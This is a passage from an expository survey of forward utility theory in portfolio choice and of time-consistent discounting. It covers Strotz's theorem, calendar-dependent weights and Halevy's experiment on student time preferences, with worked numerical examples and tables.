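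Angoshtari and colleagues generalize this using the product of I₁(y) and y^(−log_a b). At most one solution makes this product tend to zero as y grows without limit, and at most one makes it tend to zero as y approaches zero. In the double-or-halve market the exponent is 1, so the product is again wealth times marginal utility, which measures what a 1% gain in wealth is worth. The first condition requires that worth to tend to zero as the investor approaches ruin, and the second requires it to tend to zero as she becomes very rich. Square-root utility meets the first condition and R = 3 meets the second. Logarithmic utility meets neither, because a 1% gain is worth the same at every wealth. The conditions resemble the elasticity condition that guarantees a best plan when utility at a final date is given.

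They also lead to a formula for the solution. In the double-or-halve market, the investor can rewrite the equation as I₁(y) = 3I₀(3y/2) − 2I₁(2y) and substitute it into itself again and again, which gives

I₁(y) = 3[I₀(3y/2) − 2I₀(3y) + 4I₀(6y) − …].

For 2√x, the successive sums are 1.333, 0.667, 1 and 0.833 times 1/y², and they converge to 8/9 times 1/y². The remainder after many substitutions is a large multiple of I₁ at a very high marginal utility, and it vanishes exactly when the condition near ruin holds. Angoshtari and colleagues show that, under their conditions on the starting utility, the only positive solution is this series or a similar one that uses ever lower marginal utilities.

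Which investor faces the ambiguity depends on the market. The logarithmic investor faces it whenever a rise and a fall are equally likely, whatever the size of the moves. If the stock that doubles or halves rises with probability 60%, the exceptional investor has a relative risk aversion of about 1.58, and the logarithmic investor has a unique continuation. Angoshtari and colleagues call the exceptional case pathological and leave open which of its solutions is right.

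Another way to choose a continuation is to restrict the kind of utility function. Angoshtari considers inverse marginals that are weighted sums or averages of powers of y, and proves that under a mild condition each has exactly one continuation of the same kind. For ln x, this is the plain logarithm, because no mixture of powers oscillates. An investor with this kind of utility acts as though she had split her money between several people, each with constant relative risk aversion.

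Suppose that I₀(y) = 1/y + 1/y², with wealth in thousands of dollars. With $2,000, she invests $1,000 as a logarithmic investor would and $1,000 as a square-root investor would, which puts 75% of her wealth in stock. With $110, the logarithmic part dominates and she holds 55% in stock, and with $110,000 she holds 95%. The weight on 1/y² is multiplied by 8/9 every period, so the next date's function is 1/y + (8/9)/y², and after 20 periods she would hold only 57% in stock with $2,000. Her attitude to risk at a given wealth changes over time even though she is time-consistent and the market has not changed. Strub and Zhou (2020), in *Evolution of the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk-tolerance for predictable forward utility processes*, study how risk tolerance changes in this way from one date to the next.

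### Trading more often than evaluating

In *Predictable Forward Performance Processes: Infrequent Evaluation and Applications to Human-Machine Interactions*, Liang, Strub and Wang (2023) let the investor trade several times between evaluations. She knows the odds for the whole evaluation period when it begins, and the two conditions apply only at evaluation dates. The equation then has one term for every path the price can take between those dates.

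With two trades per evaluation and U₀(x) = 2√x, the next utility in the double-or-halve market is (8/9) × 2√x, the same as multiplying by the single-trade factor of about 0.943 twice. Liang, Strub and Wang prove that whenever the investor can solve the equation for every trade in turn, updating her utility after each trade gives the same final utility and wealth as updating it only at the end. So she never uses her knowledge of the later odds.

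They apply the model to an expert who supplies a trading program with estimates of the market. Each update costs 0.2% of wealth. In their example the stock rises or falls by 20%. The chance of a rise starts at 60% and can drift by about 1% of its value with every trade since the last update. After 12 trades, the worst-case expected utility is 98% of its starting level with an update before every trade, 99.3% with one every third trade, and 93% with none after the start. Updating every third trade is still best over 24 trades, and they prove that the best interval does not depend on the total length of the investment. If the odds become less certain soon after each update, the expert may do better to update less often, because fresh estimates lose their value quickly.

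### Other markets and preferences

The construction extends to any market that has a single pricing kernel over each period, including markets with continuous trading. With ρ for the kernel over the period, the equation becomes

E[ρI₁(yρ)] = I₀(y),

which requires tomorrow's best wealth to cost exactly what the investor has today. Strub and Zhou showed that solving this equation is equivalent to solving the inverse investment problem, and Angoshtari gave conditions under which the investor can repeat the step from period to period. With the stock from Merton's problem, an investor with R = 3 who evaluates once a year goes from −1/(2x²) to −1.03/(2x²) and keeps half her wealth in stock.

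*Predictable Relative Forward Performance Processes* (2023) studies competing investors and applies the supermartingale and martingale conditions to each investor's wealth minus a multiple of the group's average. *Rank-Dependent Predictable Forward Performance Processes* (2024) covers investors who distort probabilities. *Forward recursive aggregator systems and the forward Epstein-Zin recursive paradigm* (2026) extends forward utilities to recursive preferences and allows horizons to roll forward.

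*Deep numerical schemes for systems of Ergodic BSDEs* (2026) gives the investor one utility function for each market regime. Her utility jumps to a different function when the regime switches, so she does not know in advance which function she will use next. Her preferences are still time-consistent if the largest expected rate of change of utility over all strategies, including the effect of possible jumps, is always zero.

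## Building utilities forward in continuous time

An investor who updates her utility once a period knows the next function before the period begins. If she trades and updates continuously, there is no next date, and her utility function can change with the news at any moment. Musiela and Zariphopoulou (2009, *Portfolio choice under space-time monotone performance criteria*) define a forward utility as a random function Uₜ(x) that depends only on information available at time t and rises with wealth x at a decreasing rate. Utility is a supermartingale along every admissible wealth process and a martingale along at least one. Both conditions apply between any two times, with no final date.

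Henderson and Hobson (2007), in *Horizon-unbiased utility functions*, derived similar conditions from a different problem. An agent owns one indivisible asset, which she can sell at any time, and meanwhile invests in a market only partly correlated with it. Suppose she can trade the stock from Merton's problem, with an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, and her utility from wealth x at the time of sale is 2√x. Investing well raises her expected utility by 4.6% for each year she waits, so she would delay selling even an asset that earned nothing. With the utility 2e^(−0.045t)√x, this bias toward waiting disappears, and the timing of the sale depends on the asset itself. Liang (2024), in *Forward performance processes with unbounded market price of risk*, illustrates the same preference for one horizon over another with power utility.

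Žitković (2009), in *A Dual Characterization of Self-Generation and Exponential Forward Performances*, starts from the principle that an agent should be indifferent between two payoffs if she can turn one into the other by trading at no cost. Her utility at any time must then equal the best expected utility she can achieve by trading until any later time, a property called self-generation. The definition also covers cases where strategies can approach this best value but none attains it.

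### The drift that the two conditions force

Let λ be the market price of risk, the stock's excess return divided by its volatility σ. For the stock above, λ is 0.3. If the investor holds h dollars of stock, her wealth X follows dX = k(λ dt + dW), where k = hσ is the volatility of her wealth in dollars.

Her utility function can move too. For a fixed wealth x, write

dU = b dt + a dW,

where the drift b and the volatility a may depend on x, on time and on the past. The volatility measures how strongly the utility of x dollars responds to market news. Itô's formula has an extension for functions that are themselves random, the Itô–Ventzell formula, and it gives the drift of utility along her wealth process:

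b + kλUₓ + kaₓ + ½k²Uₓₓ.

The term kaₓ is new. If aₓ is positive, her marginal utility rises when the stock rises, so gains from a rise come when she values money more.

As in the drift argument for a value function, the two conditions require the largest drift over all k to be zero. The maximum is at k = −(λUₓ + aₓ)/Uₓₓ, which gives b = (λUₓ + aₓ)²/(2Uₓₓ) and therefore

dU = (λUₓ + aₓ)²/(2Uₓₓ) dt + a dW.

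This is a stochastic partial differential equation, an equation for a random function of time and wealth. *Stochastic partial differential equations and portfolio choice* (Musiela and Zariphopoulou, 2009) derives it for markets with many assets and sources of risk, where only the part of aₓ that traded assets can offset enters the drift. Utility must also be a true martingale along the best process, not just a local one, so solving the equation isn't quite enough.

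The drift is never positive because Uₓₓ is negative. This is necessary because an investor who holds only cash has constant wealth, and her utility must still be a supermartingale.

The best holding in dollars is −λUₓ/(σUₓₓ) − aₓ/(σUₓₓ). The first part is what she would hold if investment opportunities never changed. The second adjusts for the way her utility moves with the stock, and it is zero if the utility's volatility a doesn't depend on wealth.

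### Why the modeller chooses the volatility

The value function of an investor with a final date satisfies the same equation. Her utility at the final date is given, and working backwards produces both her earlier utilities and their volatility. In the forward problem only today's utility is given, and this doesn't determine the volatility, because many random utilities for tomorrow have the same maximum expected value today. Once the volatility is specified, the equation gives the drift.

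Musiela and Zariphopoulou compare this with interest rate models, in which the volatility of the yield curve also determines its drift. The comparison is limited because the market quotes today's yield curve but not an investor's utility.

*Asymptotic analysis of forward performance processes in incomplete markets* (2015) attributes the equation's ill-posedness to the fact that it runs forwards in time. A problem is well posed if it has exactly one solution and a small change in the data changes that solution only slightly. As in the one-period construction, working forwards has to undo an average over price moves, which magnifies any irregularity in the utility function. The equation is also nonlinear in the second derivative of U, which makes the standard methods hard to apply. According to *Forward recursive aggregator systems and the forward Epstein-Zin recursive paradigm*, mathematicians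 understand particular families of solutions well but still have no general results on the existence, uniqueness or smoothness of solutions.

### Utilities with zero volatility

The simplest family sets a = 0. Musiela and Zariphopoulou show that the utility then has the form

Uₜ(x) = u(x, Aₜ),

where Aₜ is the accumulated squared market price of risk, the integral of λ² up to time t, and u is an ordinary function that satisfies

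uₜ = uₓ²/(2uₓₓ).

Aₜ is a clock that runs faster when the market offers more return per unit of risk. With λ = 0.3 it advances by 0.09 a year, and with λ = 0.6 by 0.36. Every investor in the same market has the same clock, and her preferences enter only through the function u.

To check the two conditions, substitute u into the drift of utility along any wealth process. The terms combine into a square:

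½uₓₓ(k + λuₓ/uₓₓ)².

This is never positive, and it is zero when k = λr, where r = −uₓ/uₓₓ is the investor's risk tolerance. She therefore holds λr/σ dollars of stock.

For u = ln x − t/2, the slope in time is −½, and so is the right-hand side, since uₓ = 1/x and uₓₓ = −1/x². Risk tolerance equals wealth, so she holds λ/σ = 150% of her wealth in stock. For u = −e^(−x + t/2), both sides equal −½e^(−x + t/2). Risk tolerance is 1 at every wealth, so with x in hundreds of dollars, she always holds $150 of stock. She is the exponential investor from the discussion of doubling strategies.

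The table shows both investors over three years in which the excess return changes and volatility stays at 20%. For the end of each year, the "equivalent" columns give the wealth that has the same utility as $100 had at the start of the first year.

| Excess return in the year | Clock at year's end | Logarithmic holding | Logarithmic equivalent | Exponential holding | Exponential equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
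| 6% | 0.09 | 150% of wealth | $104.60 | $150 | $104.50 |
| 0% | 0.09 | none | $104.60 | none | $104.50 |
| 12% | 0.45 | 300% of wealth | $125.23 | $300 | $122.50 |

In the second year, taking risk earns no extra expected return, so the clock stops and the utility function doesn't change. Neither investor needed to forecast the third year during the first.

### Which starting utilities last for ever

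A change of variables turns the equation for u into a linear one. Let h(z, t) be the wealth at which marginal utility uₓ equals e^(−z + t/2). Then h satisfies

hₜ + ½h_zz = 0,

which is the heat equation with time reversed. The ordinary heat equation describes how differences in temperature even out, and this one describes how they build up again.

Musiela and Zariphopoulou use David Widder's theorem that every positive solution of this equation defined for all time is a positively weighted mixture of the functions e^(yz − y²t/2). For an investor whose wealth must stay positive, every y in the mixture is positive. At the start, the wealth at which her marginal utility equals m must therefore be a positively weighted sum or average of powers m^(−y). An investor with constant relative risk aversion R has the single power y = 1/R. Angoshtari's one-period construction used the same class of mixtures.

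The requirement excludes many reasonable-looking preferences. In a mixture, relative risk tolerance 1/R is an average of the powers y, each weighted by its share of wealth. The larger powers gain weight as the investor grows richer, so her relative risk aversion R cannot rise with wealth. For example, an investor with logarithmic utility (R = 1) when poor and R = 3 when rich has no zero-volatility utility that exists for all future times.

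Tiny departures matter too. A logarithmic investor has wealth 1/m at marginal utility m. Adding a 0.1% ripple, so that wealth becomes (1/m)[1 + 0.001 sin(10 ln m)], barely changes her preferences. But the reversed heat equation multiplies the ripple by e^(50A), which is 90 after a year with the stock from Merton's problem. After just over a year, wealth would no longer fall as marginal utility rises, as it must for any utility function.

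As in the one-period construction, an investor whose utility is a mixture can change her attitude to risk at a given wealth as time passes. If wealth can be negative, more utilities are possible, since y can be zero or negative. Musiela and Zariphopoulou give an example with risk tolerance √(x² + b²e^(−A)). If b is $100, an investor with $100 holds $212 of stock at first and $178 ten years later if her wealth is the same.

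The best wealth process is h(z₀ + Aₜ + Mₜ, Aₜ), where z₀ is the starting value of z and Mₜ is the accumulated sum of λ dW. This formula holds however λ varies, so the investor doesn't need the list of state variables she would need when working backwards. For the logarithmic investor, it gives starting wealth times e^(A/2 + M). If the weights on large y don't fall fast enough, the formula may give a strategy that satisfies the supermartingale and martingale conditions only locally. In one example, the weights follow a normal distribution and the best strategy is too risky to be admissible.

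### Choosing a volatility

Musiela and Zariphopoulou give two interpretations of a non-zero volatility. In the first, a = φU for some process φ. The utility becomes u(x, A) multiplied by a positive martingale, and the investor acts as though the market price of risk were λ + φ, so she may be more or less optimistic than the model's probabilities imply. If φ = −λ, she never holds any stock, the clock A stays at zero and her utility has no drift. For the logarithmic investor, the martingale is then the pricing kernel.

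In the second case, the investor measures wealth against a benchmark portfolio worth Y, and her utility is u(x/Y, A). The clock A now advances at a rate equal to the squared difference between λ and the benchmark's volatility. If the benchmark is the logarithmic investor's portfolio, with 150% in stock, its volatility equals λ and the clock stops. An investor with R = 3, who would hold 50% in stock without a benchmark, then copies the benchmark.

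Other volatilities come from market conditions. Bo, Capponi and Zhou (2022), in *Power Forward Performance in Semimartingale Markets with Stochastic Integrated Factors*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for power utilities to exist when the investor faces portfolio constraints and prices may jump. They also extend the zero-volatility family to these markets. Liang describes power utilities in a market driven by a factor that tends to return to its usual level. The multiplier on utility is e^(Y − gt), where Y here depends only on the factor's current value and g is the highest long-run growth rate of expected power utility. Liang also gives a different continuation for every positive value of a discount parameter.

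### Žitković's dual test

An investor can also test a forward utility with pricing kernels, as she can a plan with a final date. Let C(t, y) be the largest value of Uₜ(x) − xy over all x, the convex conjugate of her utility at time t. Žitković proves that, under a mild technical condition, U is self-generating exactly when, for every positive y:

- C(t, yHₜ) is a submartingale, a process whose expected later value is at least its present value, for every pricing kernel H;
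- C(t, yHₜ) is a martingale for at least one of them.

If the market has a single kernel H, the condition is that the conjugate C(t, yHₜ) is a martingale. For the utility −e^(−x + A/2), this conjugate is yH(ln y − 1 − M − A), where M + A is the investor's gain from her best strategy. The kernel and its product with that gain are both martingales, so the utility satisfies the condition.

The dual problem always has a solution, whereas the best strategy may not exist or may depend on which strategies the modeller allows. Žitković also explains that the theory is difficult because there is no final date. Up to a fixed date, a martingale is determined by its final value and a forward utility by its final utility function, but without a final date there is no such value or function to work back from.

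For utilities of the form −e^(−γx + K), with γ and K random, Žitković obtains a complete description. Take one stock and a second source of risk W′ that no asset covers. Under some integrability conditions, every such forward utility has the form

Uₜ(x) = −exp[−γₜ(x − Gₜ) + ½∫(λ − δ)²ds − ½∫φ²ds − ∫φ dW′].

There are three free choices. Risk tolerance 1/γ must be the value of a portfolio of stock and cash, and δ is that portfolio's volatility. G is the gain from some strategy in the stock, so the investor judges wealth against a moving reference point. The last two terms change the probabilities of the risk she can't trade.

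The restriction on γ means that, within this family, an investor's risk aversion can respond to the stock, because she can trade on it, but not to her health. Suppose her γ will be 0.01 or 0.02 next year depending on her health, which has nothing to do with the market. Today's utility would have to average two exponentials with different values of γ, and the result isn't an exponential.

### Doubt about the market, and competitors

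Everything so far assumes that the investor trusts one set of probabilities. In *Time—consistent investment under model uncertainty*, Källblad, Obłój and Zariphopoulou (2013) give her a utility, and a penalty for each alternative model of the market. She judges a strategy by its worst case, which is the lowest value of expected utility plus penalty over all the models. Less plausible models have larger penalties, so they affect her judgment only if they are very bad for her. The utility and penalties form a robust forward criterion if her utility at each time equals the highest worst-case value available to her, whichever later time she uses to evaluate strategies.

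Their main example starts from logarithmic utility and a penalty that grows with the square of the error in the investor's estimate of λ. She then holds a fixed share of what a logarithmic investor with no doubts about the estimate would hold, a rule practitioners call fractional Kelly. The more confident she is in her estimate, the larger the penalty and the more she holds. With an estimate of 0.3 and a penalty of half the squared error per year, she holds 75% of her wealth in stock instead of 150%. Her worst case is an excess return of 3%, and her utility is ln x − 0.0225t.

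Källblad and colleagues also show that a robust criterion can satisfy its defining equation and still lead to plans that the investor later abandons. The equation does not restrict how her penalties for one period relate to those for the next, so she may take seriously on Tuesday a model she dismissed on Monday. Her plans are time-consistent if the penalties are consistent with each other over time.

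*Optimal investment and consumption under forward utilities with relative performance concerns* (Broux-Quemerais, Matoussi and Zhou, 2026; first circulated in 2025) adds consumption and competitors. Each investor trades her own stock, and a common risk affects all the stocks. She divides her wealth by her competitors' average wealth raised to the power θ, and does the same with consumption. She ignores her competitors if θ = 0 and cares only about the ratio if θ = 1. The supermartingale and martingale conditions then apply to her utility of relative wealth plus the utility she has already received from relative consumption.

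Earlier work on such competition assumed zero volatility and found consumption rates that an investor could compute in advance. With volatility, the consumption rate is random and the portfolio depends on the volatility chosen. For power utilities, Broux-Quemerais and colleagues find each investor's best response to the others. Their proof that a full equilibrium exists among finitely many investors covers only a restricted case, but they get further with a model of infinitely many investors, in which no individual affects the average.

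### Too much freedom?

An investor whose utility today is ln x can hold 150%, 75% or none of her wealth in stock, depending on the volatility of her utility. Critics can fairly object that the supermartingale and martingale conditions hardly determine her preferences. *Optimal investment for all time horizons and Martin boundary of space-time diffusions* (2013) says it is not yet clear how to infer an investor's preferences from the theory, and suggests that a modeller specify the utility together with the set of allowed strategies and the outside factor on which the utility depends.

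Musiela and Zariphopoulou reply that one can ask the investor how she wants her wealth to evolve. Within the zero-volatility family, and with λ known in advance, if she wants her average wealth to be proportional to her starting wealth, she must have constant relative risk aversion R, and one target determines it. With the stock from Merton's problem, R is 3 if she wants $100 to become $135 on average after ten years, and 1 if she wants $246. She can also set a target for every date, as long as the growth rate of average wealth, measured against the clock, never falls. With a constant λ, for example, she can't ask for 3% a year for ten years and 1% after that.

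Broux-Quemerais and colleagues reply differently, by treating volatility as a second preference parameter beside risk aversion and fitting it to the portfolio that the investor wants. But if the portfolio is an input, the theory can no longer be used to choose it, and the portfolio may not identify her preferences either. Suppose three investors each hold 75% in stock. The first has R = 2 and zero volatility, the second is logarithmic but takes λ to be 0.15 too low, and the third is the doubtful logarithmic investor above. If the excess return doubles, the first and third move to 150% and the second to 225%. The first and third hold the same portfolio whatever the value of λ, although the first is cautious because she dislikes risk and the third because she distrusts her estimates.

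A better defence is that the standard method has the same freedom. Up to any fixed date, a forward utility is the value function of an investor whose utility at that date depends on what has happened by then. The standard method usually removes the freedom by assuming that utility at the final date is not random. Assuming zero volatility removes it in the forward problem, but the investor then never adjusts her holding in anticipation of changes in investment opportunities, even if her risk aversion would lead her to do so under the standard method.

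The utility of a fixed sum falls over time to offset what the investor could have earned by investing it. In the table, $100 therefore loses the most utility in the year with the best returns, which attracts the separate objection that she seems to dislike good markets. But if she knew all three years in advance and worked backwards from a final utility of ln x, her value function would fall by exactly the same amounts, since it differs from the forward utility only by a constant of 0.225. Without the fall, she would have the bias towards late dates that Henderson and Hobson set out to remove.

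The objection is stronger when she doesn't know the future. Suppose she learns at the end of the second year whether the third year's excess return will be 12% or zero, with equal probability. The logarithmic investor who works backwards gains or loses 0.09 in value on hearing the news, while the forward utility of her wealth is the same either way. Because these gains and losses don't depend on wealth, a modeller can add them to the forward utility without changing any holding. But zero-volatility utility alone doesn't measure how much better off she is in a good market or determine what she should pay to enter one.

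## Testing a discount function for time-consistency

A forward investor's utilities are consistent over time because she builds each one from the last. Someone who spends her wealth over time usually starts from a discount function instead, so she has to check whether it makes her time-consistent.

Suppose she can consume at dates 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let D(t) be the weight she gives at date 0 to utility received at date t, with D(0) = 1. Let Vₙ(w) be the highest expected utility she can get from date n onwards with wealth w, counted with these date-0 weights. Bellman's principle becomes

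Vₙ(w) = max {D(n)u(cₙ) + Eₙ[Vₙ₊₁(Wₙ₊₁)]},

where she chooses her consumption cₙ and how to invest the rest, and Wₙ₊₁ is her wealth at the next date. For any plan, define the running total

Mₙ = D(0)u(c₀) + … + D(n−1)u(cₙ₋₁) + Vₙ(Wₙ),

the discounted utility received so far plus the discounted value of what remains. Like the similar total for Dybvig's investor, it is a supermartingale under every admissible plan and a martingale under the best one.

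### Where the proof needs tomorrow's ranking

The supermartingale and martingale conditions hold for any discount function, including one that will lead a person to change her mind. They imply that the rest of her plan remains the best by her date-0 weights, which are D(1), D(2) and D(3) for dates 1, 2 and 3. But if her weights depend on distance from the present, at date 1 she gives those dates weights of 1, D(1) and D(2). She will keep to the plan, whatever her budget, only if both sets of weights rank the remaining plans in the same way.

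They do so if one set is a multiple of the other, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no ranking. An exponential function D(t) = δᵗ has this property, because the date-0 weights on later dates are δ times the date-1 weights. She can then write Bellman's principle with the value function Uₙ that she will actually use at each date:

Uₙ(w) = max {u(cₙ) + δEₙ[Uₙ₊₁(Wₙ₊₁)]}.

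### Strotz's theorem

Strotz proved that no other function of distance has this property. A person with a fixed stock to consume can gain by moving consumption between dates unless discounted marginal utility is the same at every date. Her best plan at date 0 therefore keeps λ(t)u′(cₜ) constant, where λ(t) is the weight she gives to a date at distance t. If she reconsiders at date τ, her best plan keeps λ(t − τ)u′(cₜ) constant over the remaining dates.

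One plan can satisfy both rules only if the ratio of λ(t) to λ(t − τ) is the same at every later date t. The discount function must then change at the same proportional rate at distance t as at distance t − τ. Since she may reconsider at any time, this rate must be the same at all distances, so λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k.

With discrete dates, the weights on dates 1 and 2 are D(1) and D(2) when seen from date 0, and 1 and D(1) when seen from date 1. The ratios agree only if D(2) = D(1)². Comparing dates 2 and 3 in the same way gives D(3) = D(1)³, and so on. In Strotz's illustration, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

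The theorem requires decreasing marginal utility so that the consumer spreads her consumption over several dates. Someone who values every unit of consumption equally and earns no interest will consume everything at once under any discount function that decreases with delay, leaving her no plan to revise. A discount function that fails the test leads to revisions under some budgets but not others.

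Strotz also extends the theorem to several goods, to utility that depends on past or future consumption, and to complicated constraints, provided that none of these depends on the date of the decision. Plans are then consistent if tomorrow's criterion is an increasing function of today's. With distance weights, this again requires tomorrow's weights to be a constant multiple of today's.

### A three-date example

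Suppose an agent has wealth of 1 to consume over three dates, earns no interest and gets utility 2√c from consuming c at each date. She gives the present a weight of 1 and every future date a weight of ½. Marginal utility is 1/√c, so her best plan makes consumption at each date proportional to the square of that date's weight. The squares are 1, ¼ and ¼, so she plans to consume 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

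At date 1 she has 1/3 left. Date 1 is now the present, so it has a weight of 1, while date 2 still has a weight of ½. The squares of these weights are 1 and ¼, so she changes her plan and consumes 4/15 now and 1/15 at date 2. The table compares her with two agents who keep to their plans.

| Discount function | Weights at date 0 | Weights on dates 1 and 2, seen from date 1 | Plan at date 0 | Actual consumption |
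|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half on every future date | 1, ½, ½ | 1, ½ | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 |
| Exponential, halving every period | 1, ½, ¼ | 1, ½ | 16/21, 4/21, 1/21 | 16/21, 4/21, 1/21 |
| One half on calendar dates 1 and 2 | 1, ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

By the first agent's date-0 weights, the original plan is worth 2.449. Her running total is still 2.449 at date 1, because consuming 2/3 at date 0 was part of her best plan. It would stay there if she then consumed 1/6, but consuming 4/15 lowers it to 2.408, which is equivalent to losing 3.4% of her initial wealth. By her date-1 weights, however, the revision raises the value of her remaining consumption from 1.225 to 1.291, the same gain she would get from 11% more wealth under the original plan. An agent who foresaw the revision would consume slightly more at date 0.

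Her weights are quasi-hyperbolic, meaning they have the form 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, here with β = ½ and δ = 1. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Welfare Foundations of Discounting*, show that she would have the same weights if she cared about her total welfare at each later date, with a weight of ½ on the next date, ¼ on the one after and so on. Welfare at a date includes her concern at that date for what comes later.

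In the example, her date-0 criterion is therefore 2√c₀ + ½U₁ + ¼U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are her welfare at dates 1 and 2. The revision raises U₁ by 0.066 but lowers U₂ by 0.300, so the criterion falls by 0.042. Sáez-Martí and Weibull show that an exponential discounter gives direct weight only to her welfare at the next date, and cares about later dates only through it. This is the form Bellman's principle takes when each date has its own value function. Once an exponential discounter's date-0 consumption is fixed, a choice that raises U₁ never lowers her date-0 criterion.

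### Weights that depend on the calendar

Strotz's theorem shows that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind when weights depend only on how far away a date is. Summaries of the theorem often omit this condition. The third agent in the table has weights 1, ½, ½, which are not exponential, but she keeps to her plan because the weights belong to calendar dates. At date 1 she still values dates 1 and 2 equally. Strotz's formula allows such weights because utility at each date may depend on the date itself, as in his example of birthday champagne.

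*Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) gives the general condition for a consumer who adds up utility over time, where the utility of consumption may depend on the amount, the date of consumption and the date of the decision. Her plans are consistent for every interest rate and starting wealth if and only if changing the decision date multiplies utility at every consumption date by the same factor, apart from terms that her consumption cannot affect. Her discount rate at a given future date, and her willingness to move consumption to or from that date, then do not depend on when she decides.

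For example, suppose a 40-year-old gives utility at age s a weight of 40/s, and at 50 she gives it a weight of 50/s. At both ages she weights age 50 against age 60 in the ratio 6 to 5, so she never revises her plan, even though her weights are a hyperbolic function of age and hyperbolic discounting is the usual example of inconsistency. Drouhin also gives an example in which the weights rise and fall with the seasons.

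Uncertainty about survival can produce weights that are time-consistent but not exponential. Suppose half of all 70-year-olds live to 80 and a tenth live to 90. A 70-year-old who weights utility only by her chance of being alive gives ages 70, 80 and 90 weights of 1, ½ and 1/10, which are not exponential. If she reaches 80, the weights on 80 and 90 become 1 and 1/5, so she still weights 80 five times as heavily as 90.

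The same distinction matters for groups. Suppose a couple gives equal weight to both partners, one of whom discounts by 10% a year and the other by 50%. Their average weights on years 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.7 and 0.53, so year 2 counts for 0.757 times as much as year 1. If they average again a year later with equal weights, the ratio falls to 0.7 and they revise their plan. If they instead carry forward the weights of 0.9 and 0.5 that the partners had reached by then, the ratio stays at 0.757 and the couple is consistent, but its preferences depend on the calendar and increasingly favour the patient partner. Millner (2018) argues more generally that groups can choose consistently over time, because time-consistency does not require preferences to depend only on how far away a payoff is.

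### One payoff at one date

An investor who cares only about her wealth at a fixed date can use any discount function and still be time-consistent. For example, she may value Wednesday's wealth by its logarithm and weight that utility by ¼ on Monday and ½ on Tuesday. Each day's weight multiplies every portfolio's expected utility by the same number, so she ranks portfolios the same way on both days. The results for investors with a final date therefore did not depend on how they discount.

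A conflict requires at least two dates after the present. If we remove date 2 from the three-date example, the agent plans to consume 4/5 at date 0 and 1/5 at date 1, and has nothing left to decide at date 1. A conflict can also arise if the investor chooses when to receive a payoff, because she then compares utility at different dates.

### Two agents who spend alike

The agent who revises her plan consumes (2/3, 4/15, 1/15). A consistent agent with calendar weights of 1, 0.632 and 0.316 would plan this path at date 0 and follow it. At each date both agents consume the same share of their wealth, however much they have, so an observer could not tell them apart by their spending.

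*Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* (Feigenbaum, 2015) proves that, under constant interest rates and constant relative risk aversion, every discount function that depends on distance in time has a matching set of calendar weights, and vice versa. Both produce the same consumption for an agent who replans but does not foresee replanning. The function and the weights coincide only if the function is exponential.

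We can tell the agents apart by asking each at date 0 how she would divide 1/3 between dates 1 and 2. The consistent agent chooses 4/15 and 1/15, while the inconsistent agent chooses 1/6 and 1/6 and would change her mind at date 1. Feigenbaum considers such questions largely artificial because people rarely have to choose between options that differ only in the future.

Feigenbaum proposes measuring welfare with the matching calendar weights, and finds that government programmes which hold people to their early plans can only reduce welfare. But this result follows from how the weights are constructed, since they make the path that the person actually follows the best one, and any other path she can afford must score lower. The agent in the example would gain by keeping to her first plan if welfare were measured with her own date-0 weights.

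### Halevy's test

The slogan leaves out time invariance, one of the three properties that Halevy distinguishes. Preferences are time-invariant if the weights depend only on distance. A time-invariant agent who is also time-consistent must be stationary. Suppose that in week 0 she is indifferent between $100 in week 4 and $105 in week 5. Because she is time-consistent, she is still indifferent in week 4, when the choice is between $100 at once and $105 a week later. Because she is time-invariant, she was also indifferent in week 0 between $100 at once and $105 a week later. Delaying both payments by four weeks therefore makes no difference to her, which is stationarity. Among additive preferences, only those with exponential discounting have this property.

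There is little reason to think that rationality requires stationarity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time-consistency but none in stationarity. Most experiments on discounting nevertheless test stationarity, because this can be done in a single session.

Halevy's experiment measured all three properties. Students completed lists of choices between $100 and a payment one week later, which ranged from $99 to $110 in $1 steps. The payment at which a student switched to the later option showed how much she required to wait. In week 0 the students completed one list for payments in weeks 0 and 1 and another for payments in weeks 4 and 5. In week 4 they repeated the second list without seeing their earlier answers. Other lists used payments of about $10, and Halevy's team paid out randomly selected choices.

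A student's choices are stationary if the amounts in the two week-0 lists are equal, time-consistent if the amounts in the two lists for weeks 4 and 5 are equal, and time-invariant if the amounts in the two lists with an immediate payment are equal. The table counts students by which amounts were equal. It includes a second experiment, in which the students returned after five weeks and did not know that they would face the same choice again.

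| Which required amounts were equal | Time-consistent? | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Yes | 41 | 22 |
| Only the two for the same later dates | Yes | 15 | 3 |
| Only the two from the first sitting | No | 25 | 12 |
| Only the two with an immediate payment | No | 12 | 6 |
| None | No | 24 | 16 |

By this strict count, 48% of the students in the main experiment and 42% in the second were consistent. A student may be indifferent at the point where she switches, and if answers that differ by $1 are therefore counted as equal, the shares are 60% and 56%. In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's week-0 or week-4 choice would count, so she might have repeated her answer only to avoid the risk. The second experiment removed this reason, and the shares were similar.

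A test in a single sitting would often have misclassified students. In the main experiment it would have labelled 51 students inconsistent, although 15 of them kept to their choices, and the other 66 consistent, although 25 of them did not. Only 3 of the 117 students exactly fitted the textbook pattern of unchanging preferences with more impatience about immediate payments than about distant ones. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became more impatient as the payment drew near, which is not significantly different from half.

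On average, the students required $103.68 to wait a week in the first sitting and $104.92 four weeks later, so time-invariance failed most clearly. Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash. Of the 25 who chose the immediate $100 every time in at least one sitting, only 4 were time-invariant. Halevy suggests that the students who were consistent but not stationary may have doubted that the experimenter would pay in four weeks. Such a student discounts the first month heavily, with weights that behave like the 70-year-old's survival probabilities, and has no reason to change her choice if the payment does arrive.

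### Later experiments

In the closest follow-up, *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2017), Janssens, Kramer and Swart gave 240 people from farming households in Nigeria ten vouchers each to divide between two dates a month apart. A voucher was worth 200 naira at the later date and between 100 and 200 at the earlier one. The participants made one division for the coming month and one for a month that began two months later. Just before that later month began, the researchers unexpectedly let them revise the second division.

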